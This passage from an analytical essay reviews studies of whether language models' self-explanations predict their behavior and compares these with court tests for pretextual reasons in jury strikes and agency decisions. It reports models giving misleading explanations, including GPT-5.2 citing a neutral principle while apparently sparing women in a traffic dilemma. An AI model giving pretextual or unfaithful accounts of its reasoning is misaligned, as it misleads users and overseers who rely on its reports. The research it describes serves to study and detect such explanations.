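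The three weaker predictors gained 11 or 12 percentage points from the explanations, while the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about five. The stronger predictors had less room to improve because they were already right nearly 80% of the time without them.

Without an explanation, all five predictors expected too many changes. When a model had given the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted different answers 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations cut these errors by roughly a third to a half, but any confident defense of the first answer might have had some of the same effect by making that answer sound settled.

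Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing the explanation for each answer with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For example, they used Claude 4.5's explanation in place of GPT-5's. If any sensible explanation helps equally, the swap should not change how well the model can be predicted.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
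|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the second record, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they had its own explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

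The researchers conclude that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, meaning information that an outside observer lacks. The advantage was consistent but small. A model from another family, given only the question and the answer, wrote explanations that provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. A model could also have this advantage without any ability to examine its own decision-making. If GPT-5.2 generally treats short tenure as a warning sign, that tendency will affect both its predictions about employees and anything it writes about them, including its explanations.

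The last column of the earlier table shows the share of explanations that the researchers call "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after seeing them. It ranged from about 5% to 15%, depending on the model. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the average predictor was wrong 18% of the time. If the five had made their mistakes independently, all of them would have been wrong in about 0.02% of cases, but they were all wrong in 7.7%.

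Something therefore led the predictors to make the same mistakes, and it may often have been the explanation. But the count can include questions that they would all have got wrong without the explanation, and questions on which the model's second answer was a fluke.

### Odd behavior in real conversations

People rarely ask a chatbot to classify rows of a table. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do in ordinary use. Its system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A second model reads 30 responses to each prompt, looks for unexpected behavior, and then edits the prompt in various ways to find out what causes it.

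In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain computer code that included a function for picking random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code did not use them as upper and lower limits. Gemma misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which did not affect how the code worked, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

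CHIVE tests predictions of whether a particular edit, such as renaming the inputs, would change the behavior. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by 15 points or less. The researchers dropped edits with effects in between.

Researchers asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own odd behavior. Five other language models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted the two models' behavior. The five predictors did just as well from the conversation alone as they did with the self-explanations.

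The researchers next trained both models on CHIVE's findings, with 21,780 examples for the smaller model and 33,922 for the larger. Each example described the causes of a behavior and the experiments that supported them. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors, but strong predictors did worse with them than without. The models had learned to make confident claims about which edits would change their behavior, and those claims were often wrong. Strong predictors could already judge most edits well by reading the conversation, so believing a false explanation was more likely to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

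In a separate test, the researchers planted a hint in a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and asked each model why it had answered as it did. After training, the larger model's explanations correctly stated whether the hint was responsible 68% of the time, up from 59% before training. The smaller model did not improve.

Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged access and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behavior, and trained a Llama model of similar size on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did. The result was the same when the models switched roles. These were yes-or-no predictions after extensive training, so the finding does not directly contradict Mayne's, but it is a reason to be cautious about a gap of two to four points.

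### Why the two studies disagree

Qwen3-8B appears in both studies, so the choice of model does not explain the disagreement. Its explanations had an NSG of 29% in Mayne's test and gave no uplift in CHIVE's. The main cause is also unlikely to be that Qwen3-8B could reason at length before answering only in Mayne's test, because most of the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason that way, did well in that test.

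Stronger predictors gain less, and CHIVE used some very strong ones. But its weaker predictors gained nothing from the untrained explanations either.

Karvonen's team suggests that the tasks are responsible, which seems right. A typical heart record lists nine facts, so an explanation that mentions three or four covers much of what could differ in the next record. In a long conversation, almost any phrase might matter, and the explanation may never mention the one the researchers edited.

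CHIVE also deliberately collects behavior that is hard to explain. If Gemma could have reported that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it, it might have read the code correctly. By contrast, when a model classifies a heart patient, the sensible medical reasons are often the ones that affect its answer, so a merely plausible explanation has a good chance of being useful.

The form of the question may matter too. A CHIVE predictor has to judge whether renaming "max" and "min" would fix the mistake, and can tell from the question that the names might be the cause. That is much of what the predictor would have learned from a good explanation.

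Other kinds of explanation also failed to improve predictions in CHIVE's test. The researchers gave predictors three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or lists of concepts. One predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.814 without the tools, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools' output nearly always included both the edited feature and the behavior, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other.

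If Ana's lender used a language model to read application forms, the model's explanations would probably perform more like those in Mayne's study, because every form contains the same few kinds of facts. An explanation of why a customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy would be closer to CHIVE's cases.

### Reasoning, rationales and highlighted text

The usefulness of a self-explanation also depends on its kind. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared several kinds on 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. Three small language models answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to the second question in each pair. This experiment also had no human predictors.

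The models wrote two of the explanations themselves, one as step-by-step reasoning before the answer and the other as a short justification after it. The others were feature attributions. Software altered parts of the passage to test which ones affected the answer, then reported the most influential sentence, the most influential word, or both. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

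| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

A plain report of which sentence was most influential helped predict the models far better than their own justifications did. Rewriting the attribution to read more smoothly did not make it useful, which fits the earlier finding that plausibility and precision are unrelated.

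The large gains from step-by-step reasoning should be interpreted with some caution, because the reasoning can nearly answer the second question while revealing little about how that particular model thinks. In one successful prediction, the second question asked when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The model had already written in its reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5 mini saw this reasoning and correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

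Swapping the explanations supports this suspicion. Llama's reasoning improved GPT-5 mini's predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and its predictions of the other two models by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that would help predict any of the three models.

Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations for users helped predictors more than their private reasoning did. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts of the reasoning. Reasoning about a passage may also contain facts relevant to the next question about that passage, while reasoning about one heart patient contains no facts about another.

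### What people gained

Human predictors have gained much less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested 28 university student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. The students predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no follow-up questions, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then after seeing it.

The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, too few to be confident that the explanations helped. The volunteers always predicted without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the increase. Their average confidence also rose, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

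The study concludes that explanations help people anticipate a model's behavior. It would be safer to conclude from these figures that explanations made people much more confident and perhaps slightly more accurate.

The volunteers' notes suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also covered the follow-up question, but many contained no such rule. For example, GPT-4's explanation for why you could not replace bowling pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars was that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight and the game would damage them. The follow-up question was about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. A reader could use the explanation to support either answer, since the modification removes the first objection but not the second. On follow-ups that changed a condition like this, people were right only 36% of the time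 without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing at random.

The same study used two language models as predictors, and they seemed to gain far more from the explanations than people did. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1. But people had to guess every time, while the models could decline, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Some of the models' gain could therefore come from refusing less often rather than guessing better. The table separates these two effects for one set of follow-up questions, written by GPT-3.5. The model figures are for GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, while the volunteers saw a smaller sample that also included justifications written after the answer.

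| Predictor | Questions answered | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% → 100% | 56% → 54% | 56% → 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% → 77% | 36% → 66% | 81% → 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% → 80% | 49% → 69% | 83% → 87% |

Most of the models' improvement came from answering more questions. Their accuracy on the questions they answered rose by only about four points. Explanations evidently made the models guess more often, much as they made people more confident.

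The explanations still helped the models somewhat, since the models attempted more questions without becoming less accurate. But reporting only the 30-point gain would have badly overstated what the explanations did for people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 were meant to stand in for human judges, yet their predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

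### Predictors that already know the answer

Researchers use language models as predictors because the models are cheap to run. Mayne's group collected hundreds of thousands of predictions, which would have been impractical with volunteers. But a language model already has a lot of information about most tasks, so it may not need the explanation to make its prediction.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using models that classify text, for example by sorting biographies by occupation. Separate software or another language model produced the explanations, so they were not self-explanations. But the weaknesses the researchers found were in the predictors, and could also affect tests of self-explanations.

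They tested predictors on equal numbers of cases that the classifier had got right and wrong, the same precaution that Hase and Bansal took with people. A predictor that always chose the correct category would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, language models given only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70%. To reach 70%, a predictor must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches all of the classifier's correct answers. The predictors were apparently doing the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes.

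The content of an explanation sometimes made no difference to predictors' scores. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation method associated dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed academic words, such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", as evidence against "dentist". Predictors averaged 71.2% with either method. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

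An obvious remedy is to rename the categories "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that the predictor must learn from the explanations what they mean. But Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then help simply by revealing a category's name. They invented a useless explanation that did only this, pairing "Class 0" with the concept "surgeon", and it beat every genuine concept-based method they tried. Once a predictor knew that "Class 0" meant surgeons, it could go back to classifying the biographies itself.

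The same thing could happen with Ana's lender. If a researcher replaced "accept" and "refuse" with "A" and "B", a letter that revealed only that B meant refusal would greatly improve a predictor's score, even though it contained nothing about income, payment history or time at address.

Poché's group recommends testing more cases where the explained model is wrong, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, using several predictors, and always including a useless explanation that gives away the labels. They found that explanations helped most clearly on a difficult task, telling apart similar emotions such as anger and annoyance. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so more capable models might make better use of explanations and also know even more about the tasks.

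These problems do not invalidate Mayne's results, because the NSG subtracts what a predictor can do unaided, so shared knowledge cannot produce a gain by itself. But shared knowledge does make the size of the gain a poor guide to what a person would learn. Someone with no medical training cannot diagnose a heart patient herself, so an explanation might help her more than it helps GPT-5 mini. It might also help her less, because she could miss a detail that GPT-5 mini would use. Researchers could settle the question by giving people some of Mayne's records, which are only a few lines long.

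## Acceptable reasons and actual reasons

In Mayne's study, GPT-5.2 had to choose which pedestrians a car should hit, and it justified its choice by a principle that many people accept. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes, its next answer violated that principle. The original explanation was one of those that misled all five predictors.

An acceptable reason would justify a decision if it were an actual reason. An actual reason is one that helped to produce the decision. A stated reason can be both, but if it is acceptable and not actual, it is a pretext. Suppose a loan officer turns Ana down because of her ethnic background but writes "length of residence" on the form. Ana did move recently, and lenders may refuse people for that, but it is not why the officer refused her.

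American courts often ask separately whether a reason is acceptable and whether it is genuine. They have done this many times in jury selection.

### Beards and unkempt hair

In American criminal trials, each side can remove a limited number of prospective jurors without showing that they are unsuitable. These removals are called peremptory strikes. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use them to exclude people because of race. If a defendant can point to signs of discrimination, such as a run of strikes against Black jurors, the prosecutor must give a race-neutral reason for each strike. The judge then decides whether the strike was really about race.

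In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a prosecutor's reason for striking a juror does not have to be "persuasive, or even plausible" when the prosecutor first gives it. At a robbery trial in Missouri, the prosecutor had struck a Black man from the jury because his long, unkempt hair, mustache and goatee looked "suspicious". A federal appeals court wanted a plausible reason for thinking that a man's hair would affect his work as a juror. The Supreme Court said this was too demanding, because at that stage the reason only has to be nondiscriminatory in itself and more than a bare denial of bad motives.

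The justices thought the appeals court should have asked whether the prosecutor's reason was genuine instead of whether it was reasonable. A prosecutor may have a silly but honest distrust of men with beards, and one who wants a white jury can usually think of a sensible reason to give. The judge can still disbelieve a silly reason at the next stage, and the Court expected that judges usually would.

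Justice Stevens dissented, complaining that a prosecutor could now meet the initial requirement to give a reason by observing that a juror's surname began with S, but not by admitting to a hunch. He quoted a Missouri court's worry that prosecutors would memorize a few neutral-sounding reasons and the procedure would become a "charade". He also pointed out that the trial judge had never assessed whether the prosecutor's explanation was credible. This matters because a low bar for stated reasons is defensible only if someone checks them.

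The inspector in Mrs Porter's case had to explain how he had resolved the main issues. American law lets a prosecutor give a much weaker reason for striking a juror, even a trivial one, but is stricter about whether it was his actual reason.

### Eddie Hood and Billy Graves

The usual check is to compare the jurors a prosecutor struck with those they kept. If the reason for striking a Black juror "applies just as well" to an otherwise similar juror of another race whom the prosecutor kept, that is evidence of discrimination. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Miller-El v. Dretke* reprints the main passages of the 2005 decision that set out this method.

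The U.S. Supreme Court case *Foster v. Chatman* (2016) is an unusually clear example. Timothy Foster, a young Black man, stood trial for murder in Georgia in 1987. The prosecutor, Stephen Lanier, struck all four remaining Black prospective jurors. He gave eight reasons for striking Eddie Hood, one of the four, but said at first that only one really concerned him. Hood had an 18-year-old son, about Foster's age, and Lanier said that in his experience such parents tended to sympathize with the defendant.

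Lanier kept two white jurors, Billy Graves and Martha Duncan, who also had sons of about that age.

| | Eddie Hood | Billy Graves | Martha Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Black | White | White |
| Son's age | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Son convicted of theft? | Yes | No | No |
| Expected from Lanier's reason | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| What Lanier did | Struck | Kept | Kept |

This is a counterfactual test of a stated reason. Imagine a predictor who knows that Lanier struck Hood and has read his explanation. The researcher then changes the input by describing Graves, and asks what Lanier will do. Graves's son is a year younger than Hood's, which should make no difference, so the predictor wrongly says that Lanier will strike Graves. Someone who thought that Lanier was removing Black jurors would have predicted all three decisions correctly.

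Graves was, if anything, the greater risk. The lawyers had asked both men whether Foster's age would affect their choice of sentence. Hood answered "None whatsoever" and Graves "probably so". Lanier also had a strike left, having used nine of his ten.

Georgia answered that Hood and Graves differed in something besides race, because Hood's son had a conviction for theft. The trial judge had accepted this as the distinction that mattered. Tests on real cases often have this problem, because close matches are hard to find. Mayne's group could search large datasets for records that differed in at most two features, but a defense lawyer can compare only the few dozen people who turned up for jury service, and none of them will match Hood in everything except race.

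The Supreme Court dealt with the problem by asking whether the difference could plausibly have mattered. Lanier had told the trial judge that the son's offense was "basically the same thing that this defendant is charged with". The son had received a suspended sentence for stealing hubcaps from a car at a mall, and Chief Justice Roberts called Lanier's claim "nonsense". Roberts was surely right, but a prosecutor might still worry about a father whose son had been through the local courts, even for a minor offense. The comparison with Graves can't by itself rule out that Lanier had this worry.

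Lanier also changed his main reason later, saying that "the bottom line" was Hood's membership of the Church of Christ. He thought its members were reluctant to impose the death penalty and claimed that three others had been excused for opposing it. In fact, one was more than five months pregnant, another had given incomprehensible answers, and the third had already made up her mind about Foster's guilt.

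Lanier gave eleven reasons for striking Marilyn Garrett, another Black juror, including that she was divorced and that, at 34, she was too young. But he had accepted three of the four divorced white jurors and eight white jurors under 36, one of whom was 21 and served on the jury.

A long list of reasons makes this sort of test harder to apply, because nobody else will match on all eleven. The justices considered the reasons one at a time, which could be unfair to a prosecutor who was really concerned about a combination of them. Mrs Porter's inspector, for example, relied on her status, her health and the lack of another site together. But Lanier's reasons failed even where he had called them decisive.

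Foster also used Georgia's open records law to obtain the prosecution's file, which few defendants get. In it, someone had highlighted the names of Black jurors in green. A handwritten list headed "definite NO's" began with the five Black jurors who had qualified. Lanier had told the court that he was undecided about Garrett until the last morning, but her name was on the list. Nearly thirty years after the trial, the justices concluded that race had been a substantial motive for both strikes.

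### Comparing two explanations

Comparing jurors can show that a stated reason is not credible without showing what the real reason was. In *Miller-El*, the justices went further and asked which of two explanations fit the facts better.

The Texas prosecutors described the death penalty to prospective jurors before asking for their views on it. Most heard a bland description, but some heard a graphic account of a man strapped to a gurney and injected until dead. The prosecutors used the graphic version with 53% of Black panel members and 6% of white ones. Thomas Miller-El, the defendant, said the prosecutors were trying to provoke doubts that would justify a strike. The state said they used it on people whose questionnaires showed mixed feelings about the death penalty, regardless of race.

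If the state was right, people with mixed feelings should have heard the graphic version about equally often, whatever their race. All four of the Black members with mixed feelings heard it, but only one of the three others did. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the state's reason also didn't explain why four of the eight Black members who heard the graphic version were given it. The justices concluded that race explained the pattern much better.

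A half-true reason can produce a fairly large simulatability gain, because the gain is measured only against having no explanation. The justices compared the stated reason with a specific suspected one. A pretext is more likely to fail that test, because the suspected reason may predict the decisions better.

It took Miller-El 17 years to win. By Justice Breyer's count, six of the judges who had considered his claim found discrimination and sixteen did not. Breyer doubted that any legal test could reliably identify discriminatory strikes, partly because the basis for a strike "may be invisible even to the prosecutor". If so, a prosecutor could sincerely give a false reason. Whether the prosecutor was lying or mistaken matters in law, because the judge is looking for purposeful discrimination, but a failed prediction does not show which of the two happened.

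### The 2026 ruling

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), decided 5–4 on May 28. Terry Pitchford, who is Black, faced the death penalty at his trial in Mississippi, where the prosecutor struck four of the five Black prospective jurors. The prosecutor said that one had come back to court 15 minutes late, two had brothers with convictions for violence, and the fourth was young, unmarried and a father, like Pitchford. The trial judge called each reason race-neutral and moved on.

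The majority held that the defense must also have a chance to argue that the stated reasons "were not the actual reasons", and that the judge must then decide whether they were. Justice Kavanaugh added that comparing the struck jurors with similar white jurors is often the only way to prove discrimination at that stage. The dissenters thought that Pitchford's lawyers had relied on the numbers during jury selection and had raised the comparison too late.

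The ruling concerned procedure, and the majority did not decide whether the prosecutor's reasons were false. But Denning notes in *Case Summary* that the same prosecutor and trial judge had appeared in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), in which the Supreme Court found that race had been a substantial motive for striking a Black juror.

### The census question

Judges are far less willing to question the sincerity of a government agency. They normally consider only the explanation the agency gave at the time and the official record behind it. They may not reject a stated reason just because the agency also had other reasons, including political ones. A court needs a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before it can look into officials' actual thinking.

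The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a rare case in which challengers managed this. The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau advised against the question because it expected about 5% fewer noncitizen households to respond and thought it could get better data from existing records. Ross considered this advice and explained why he found it inconclusive.

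The Court held that Ross's decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained". He would have won if the case had been only about whether his reasons were good enough. But a few pages later, the Court found that his reason "seems to have been contrived".

By then the record included more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. They showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get a request for it from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, without success. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers became interested only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General, and Commerce staff helped write the Justice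 Department's request.

The judges had no second census to compare with this one, as they had a second juror to compare with Hood, but they could still ask what people would have done if the stated reason were true. A department that needed better data would presumably want to discuss the best way to get it, but the Justice Department turned down the Census Bureau's offer to talk about alternatives. Someone who believed the official account would have expected Ross to drop the idea if the civil rights lawyers had said no, but his staff's earlier efforts suggest that they would have tried another office.

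The *Chenery* rule, which stops agencies from defending a decision with reasons they think of later, did not help here. Ross gave his reason at the proper time and in the proper memo, even though he had made his decision before he had that reason.

The victory was limited, because the Court sent the decision back for a better explanation and did not hold that the question itself was unlawful. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it is rare for judges to see such a full record of an informal agency decision, "and it should be". Justice Thomas, who dissented on this point, said that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He thought the documents showed at most that Ross had additional motives, and predicted that opponents of every controversial policy would now allege pretext.

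Even strong suspicions about the real reason for a policy may not be enough to stop it. In 2025 the government revoked deportation protections for Haitians and Syrians, and lawyers for the Haitians argued in *Mullin v. Doe* that the "true reason" was the president's racial animus. Officials denied this, and in 2026 the Court let them go ahead with the revocations (Brown, 2026, *The Supreme Court tackled race, history and the law*).

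The law therefore treats mixed motives differently in jury selection and agency decisions. A prosecutor who strikes a juror partly because of her job and substantially because of her race has broken the law. An agency that gives one genuine reason and leaves three others unstated usually has not broken the law, even though a reader who knew only the stated reason might predict its next decision badly.

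### GPT-5.2 and the pedestrians

Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car could carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. The model chose to carry straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women.

| | Straight on kills | Swerving kills | GPT-5.2's choice | Who dies |
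|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | Four men | Four women | Straight on | Four men |
| Sexes swapped | Four women | Four men | Swerve | Four men |

The principle it had cited predicts "straight on" both times. A rule of sparing the women, which the explanation never mentioned, predicts both answers.

A court that read only the first answer would probably find nothing wrong with it. The explanation is clear, addresses the main issue, and gives a recognized principle for breaking a tie. An English judge would have no "genuine" doubt about the reason for the decision. Under *Purkett*, the reason is neutral on its face. An American judge reviewing an agency would need strong evidence of bad faith before looking beyond the stated reason, and the answer contains no such evidence.

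The judge would change her view if she saw both answers, because the stated reason applies equally well to the swapped case and the model did not follow it there. English inspectors who depart from an earlier decision on similar facts should explain why, and "because these ones are women" would probably not be an acceptable explanation.

It would still be hasty to call this a pretext like Lanier's reasons. The researchers recorded one answer to each question, so the switch could be a fluke. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma, which makes a fluke less likely, although this is one example picked from a thousand pairs. Asking each version fifty times would settle whether it was a fluke. But even a consistent switch would not show that the model knew its explanation was false, because Breyer's doubts about whether prosecutors know their own reasons apply at least as strongly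 to a language model.

The example is also not typical. Mayne's group checked which changes made an explanation more likely to mislead all five predictors. For each feature, they divided the rate of misleading explanations when the feature changed by the rate when it stayed the same. When the models judged people's incomes, this ratio was about 1.4 for education and 1.25 for occupation, but about 1.0 for sex, race and age. In the traffic dilemmas, it was only about 1.1 for social values such as a preference for one sex. The group concluded that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts, and are not generally hiding social bias.

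That is reassuring about how common the problem is, but it provides less evidence about whether the models' explanations disclose the effect of sex when it does influence an answer. If changing a person's sex rarely changed the models' judgments of income, the ratio for sex would be close to 1 whether or not their explanations disclosed its effect when there was one.

### Variants that leave the hidden factor alone

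Prediction tests are good at exposing pretexts, but only if they change the factor that the explanation leaves out. Mayne's team exposed GPT-5.2's explanation by swapping the pedestrians' sexes. If the team had varied the number of pedestrians but not their sex, the same explanation might have scored well.

In one bad case, a dishonest lender uses Ana's scorecard, with the same pass mark of 60, but secretly takes ten points off anyone from one neighborhood. Ben, who lives there, gets 24 points for income, 27 for payment history and 12 for time at address. His total of 63 would get him the loan if he lived anywhere else. The lender tells Ben in a letter that he needed 70 points and fell short mainly because of his time at address. A researcher then tests the letter on five versions of Ben's application.

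| Version of Ben's application | Points before the secret deduction | Actual result | Prediction from the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 63 | Refuse | Refuse ✓ |
| Address 18 | 69 | Refuse | Refuse ✓ |
| Address 21 | 72 | Accept | Accept ✓ |
| Income 32 | 71 | Accept | Accept ✓ |
| Different neighborhood | 63 | Accept | Refuse ✗ |

As long as Ben stays in his neighborhood, the false letter predicts every decision correctly, because taking ten points off everyone in the test has the same effect as raising the pass mark by ten. The researcher could try another thousand combinations of income, payment history and time at address without finding a wrong prediction. Changing Ben's neighborhood would immediately show that the letter is false.

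Foster's lawyers knew which factor to check because the law specified it. Race and sex are also obvious factors to vary in tests of AI systems, but few people would think to vary names like "max" and "min", which confused Gemma.

The party that writes the explanation can also pick the most flattering of several reasons, true or false. If it runs the prediction test too, it can choose variants on which that reason predicts well. Ben's lender, for example, could publish its results for only the first four rows.

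### Proving that an explanation is true

Grant and Wischik expect people in Ben's position to stop accepting explanations on trust. Customers on good terms with a company may be satisfied with a general account of how it makes decisions, but in court they will demand proof that the explanation is true, and the rules of litigation will help them do so.

Grant and Wischik argue that, for a machine-learning model, this proof has to come from data. Such a model picks up patterns from many past cases, so its source code will not show why it refused somebody. The claimant will ask for detailed training data, but those records describe other people, who have privacy rights too. Removing the names is unlikely to satisfy a claimant who suspects discrimination and wants to know exactly who got what. Companies might let the other side inspect the data in a controlled setting, or show it only to the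 judge, but Grant and Wischik are skeptical of both options. They conclude that the law cannot provide both privacy and explanations.

This seems too strong. Ben's lawyer could expose the secret deduction by resubmitting Ben's application with a different address, which requires access to the model but not to anyone else's records. A court could order that access fairly easily. The training data would matter more if Ben had no idea which factor to change or wanted to know how the model came to penalize his neighborhood.

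If the lender won't let anyone run its model, Ben must again compare himself with other people. Foster could show that Lanier's reason was false only because he had Billy Graves's questionnaire and his answers in court, and the expert in CK's case wanted other customers' scores for much the same purpose. Ben would need to find someone from across town with about 63 points who got the loan, and that person may not want Ben's lawyer to see her payment history.

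## How the law treats evidence that people did not understand

Ben's letter was clear but false. Readers can also misunderstand a text that is accurate, and American courts have mostly met that problem in disputes about jury instructions. A judge tells the jurors what the law is, and they apply it to the case. A juror works out what result the instruction gives, much as a predictor uses an explanation in a forward simulation test, though an instruction is not a reason for a decision. Lawyers usually know the right answer, so researchers can measure how often jurors get it wrong.

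### The question from Lonnie Weeks's jury

In 1993 a Virginia jury convicted Lonnie Weeks of murdering a state trooper and then had to choose between death and life imprisonment. Jurors could consider death only if the prosecution proved at least one of two aggravating factors: that Weeks would remain a danger to society, or that the killing was especially vile. Even with that proof, they were free to choose life. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Weeks v. Angelone* (2000) depended on whether the jurors had understood that they had this choice.

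Under the written instruction, jurors could choose death if they found one of the factors, but had to choose life if they believed from all the evidence that death was "not justified". Lawyers read this as giving jurors a choice, but a layperson might think that proving a factor justified death.

More than four hours after they began deliberating, the jurors sent the judge a note asking for the rule to be clarified. They wanted to know whether believing Weeks was guilty of at least one of the alternatives made it their "duty as a jury to issue the death penalty," or whether they still had to decide between death and life.

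The jurors still had to choose between a death sentence and a life sentence, but the judge did not tell them so. He directed them to reread the relevant paragraph of the instruction because he did not think he could put it any more clearly. Weeks's lawyer asked the judge to add that a life sentence was still possible, and the judge declined. More than two hours later the jury sentenced Weeks to death, and the court reporter noted that most of the jurors were in tears.

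A federal appeals court ruled against Weeks. Judge Williams (1999) wrote in *Weeks v. Angelone* that "no reasonable juror" would have thought the instruction ruled out considering the evidence in his favor once an aggravating factor was proved, although the jurors who wrote the note had at least thought it might.

The Supreme Court also ruled against Weeks, by five votes to four. It had upheld the same standard instruction two years earlier, and Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that courts presume a jury understands a judge's answer to its question. Without that presumption, he thought, courts would have to overturn a verdict whenever jurors asked about something of constitutional importance, whatever the judge replied. He also cited evidence suggesting that this jury had understood. Weeks's lawyer had told the jurors in closing that they could choose life even if both factors were proved. After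 the judge's answer, they deliberated for two more hours, which would have been odd if they thought they had no choice, and did not ask again. Each juror then confirmed a verdict that said they had considered the evidence in Weeks's favor. Rehnquist saw at best a "slight possibility" of a misunderstanding, which fell short of the "reasonable likelihood" the law required.

Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought a misunderstanding was virtually certain. The jurors wrote their note after the lawyer's speech, so the speech evidently had not cleared up their confusion. The judge had referred them back to the words that confused them, and they may have thought it disrespectful to ask again. They could also have spent the two hours arguing about whether the killing was vile enough to count as an aggravating factor. The verdict forms didn't help, because neither of the two for a life sentence mentioned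 the possibility that an aggravating factor had been proved.

Stevens's argument is stronger, at least on whether the judge should have given a direct answer, which would have taken one sentence. But both he and Rehnquist were guessing at what the jurors thought from how long they took and whether they cried. The court could have asked each juror whether the law allowed a life sentence, but when it polled them, it asked only whether the verdict was theirs. Asking later would probably not have helped Weeks, because American courts ordinarily do not let jurors' statements after a trial undermine their verdict, as Kramer and Koenig (1990) explain in *Do Jurors Understand Criminal Jury Instructions?*

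### Hans Zeisel's survey

James Free, who was on death row in Illinois, had evidence from people who had not served on his jury. Hans Zeisel, a professor of law and sociology who had studied juries extensively, tested people whom a Chicago-area court had summoned for jury duty but not picked. They read a summary of the evidence at Free's trial and the sentencing instructions, then answered 18 true-or-false questions about whether imaginary jurors were following those instructions.

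One imaginary juror believed that the defendant had been a good boy and that this was reason enough to spare him. She voted for death anyway because the judge had not specifically mentioned that factor and it was unlike the ones he had mentioned. She was wrong, since jurors could consider factors not on the judge's list. In Zeisel's first test, which used the state's standard wording, 56% of the answers to the question about her were incorrect. In a second test, which used the wording from Free's trial, 40% were incorrect. People did even worse on some other questions.

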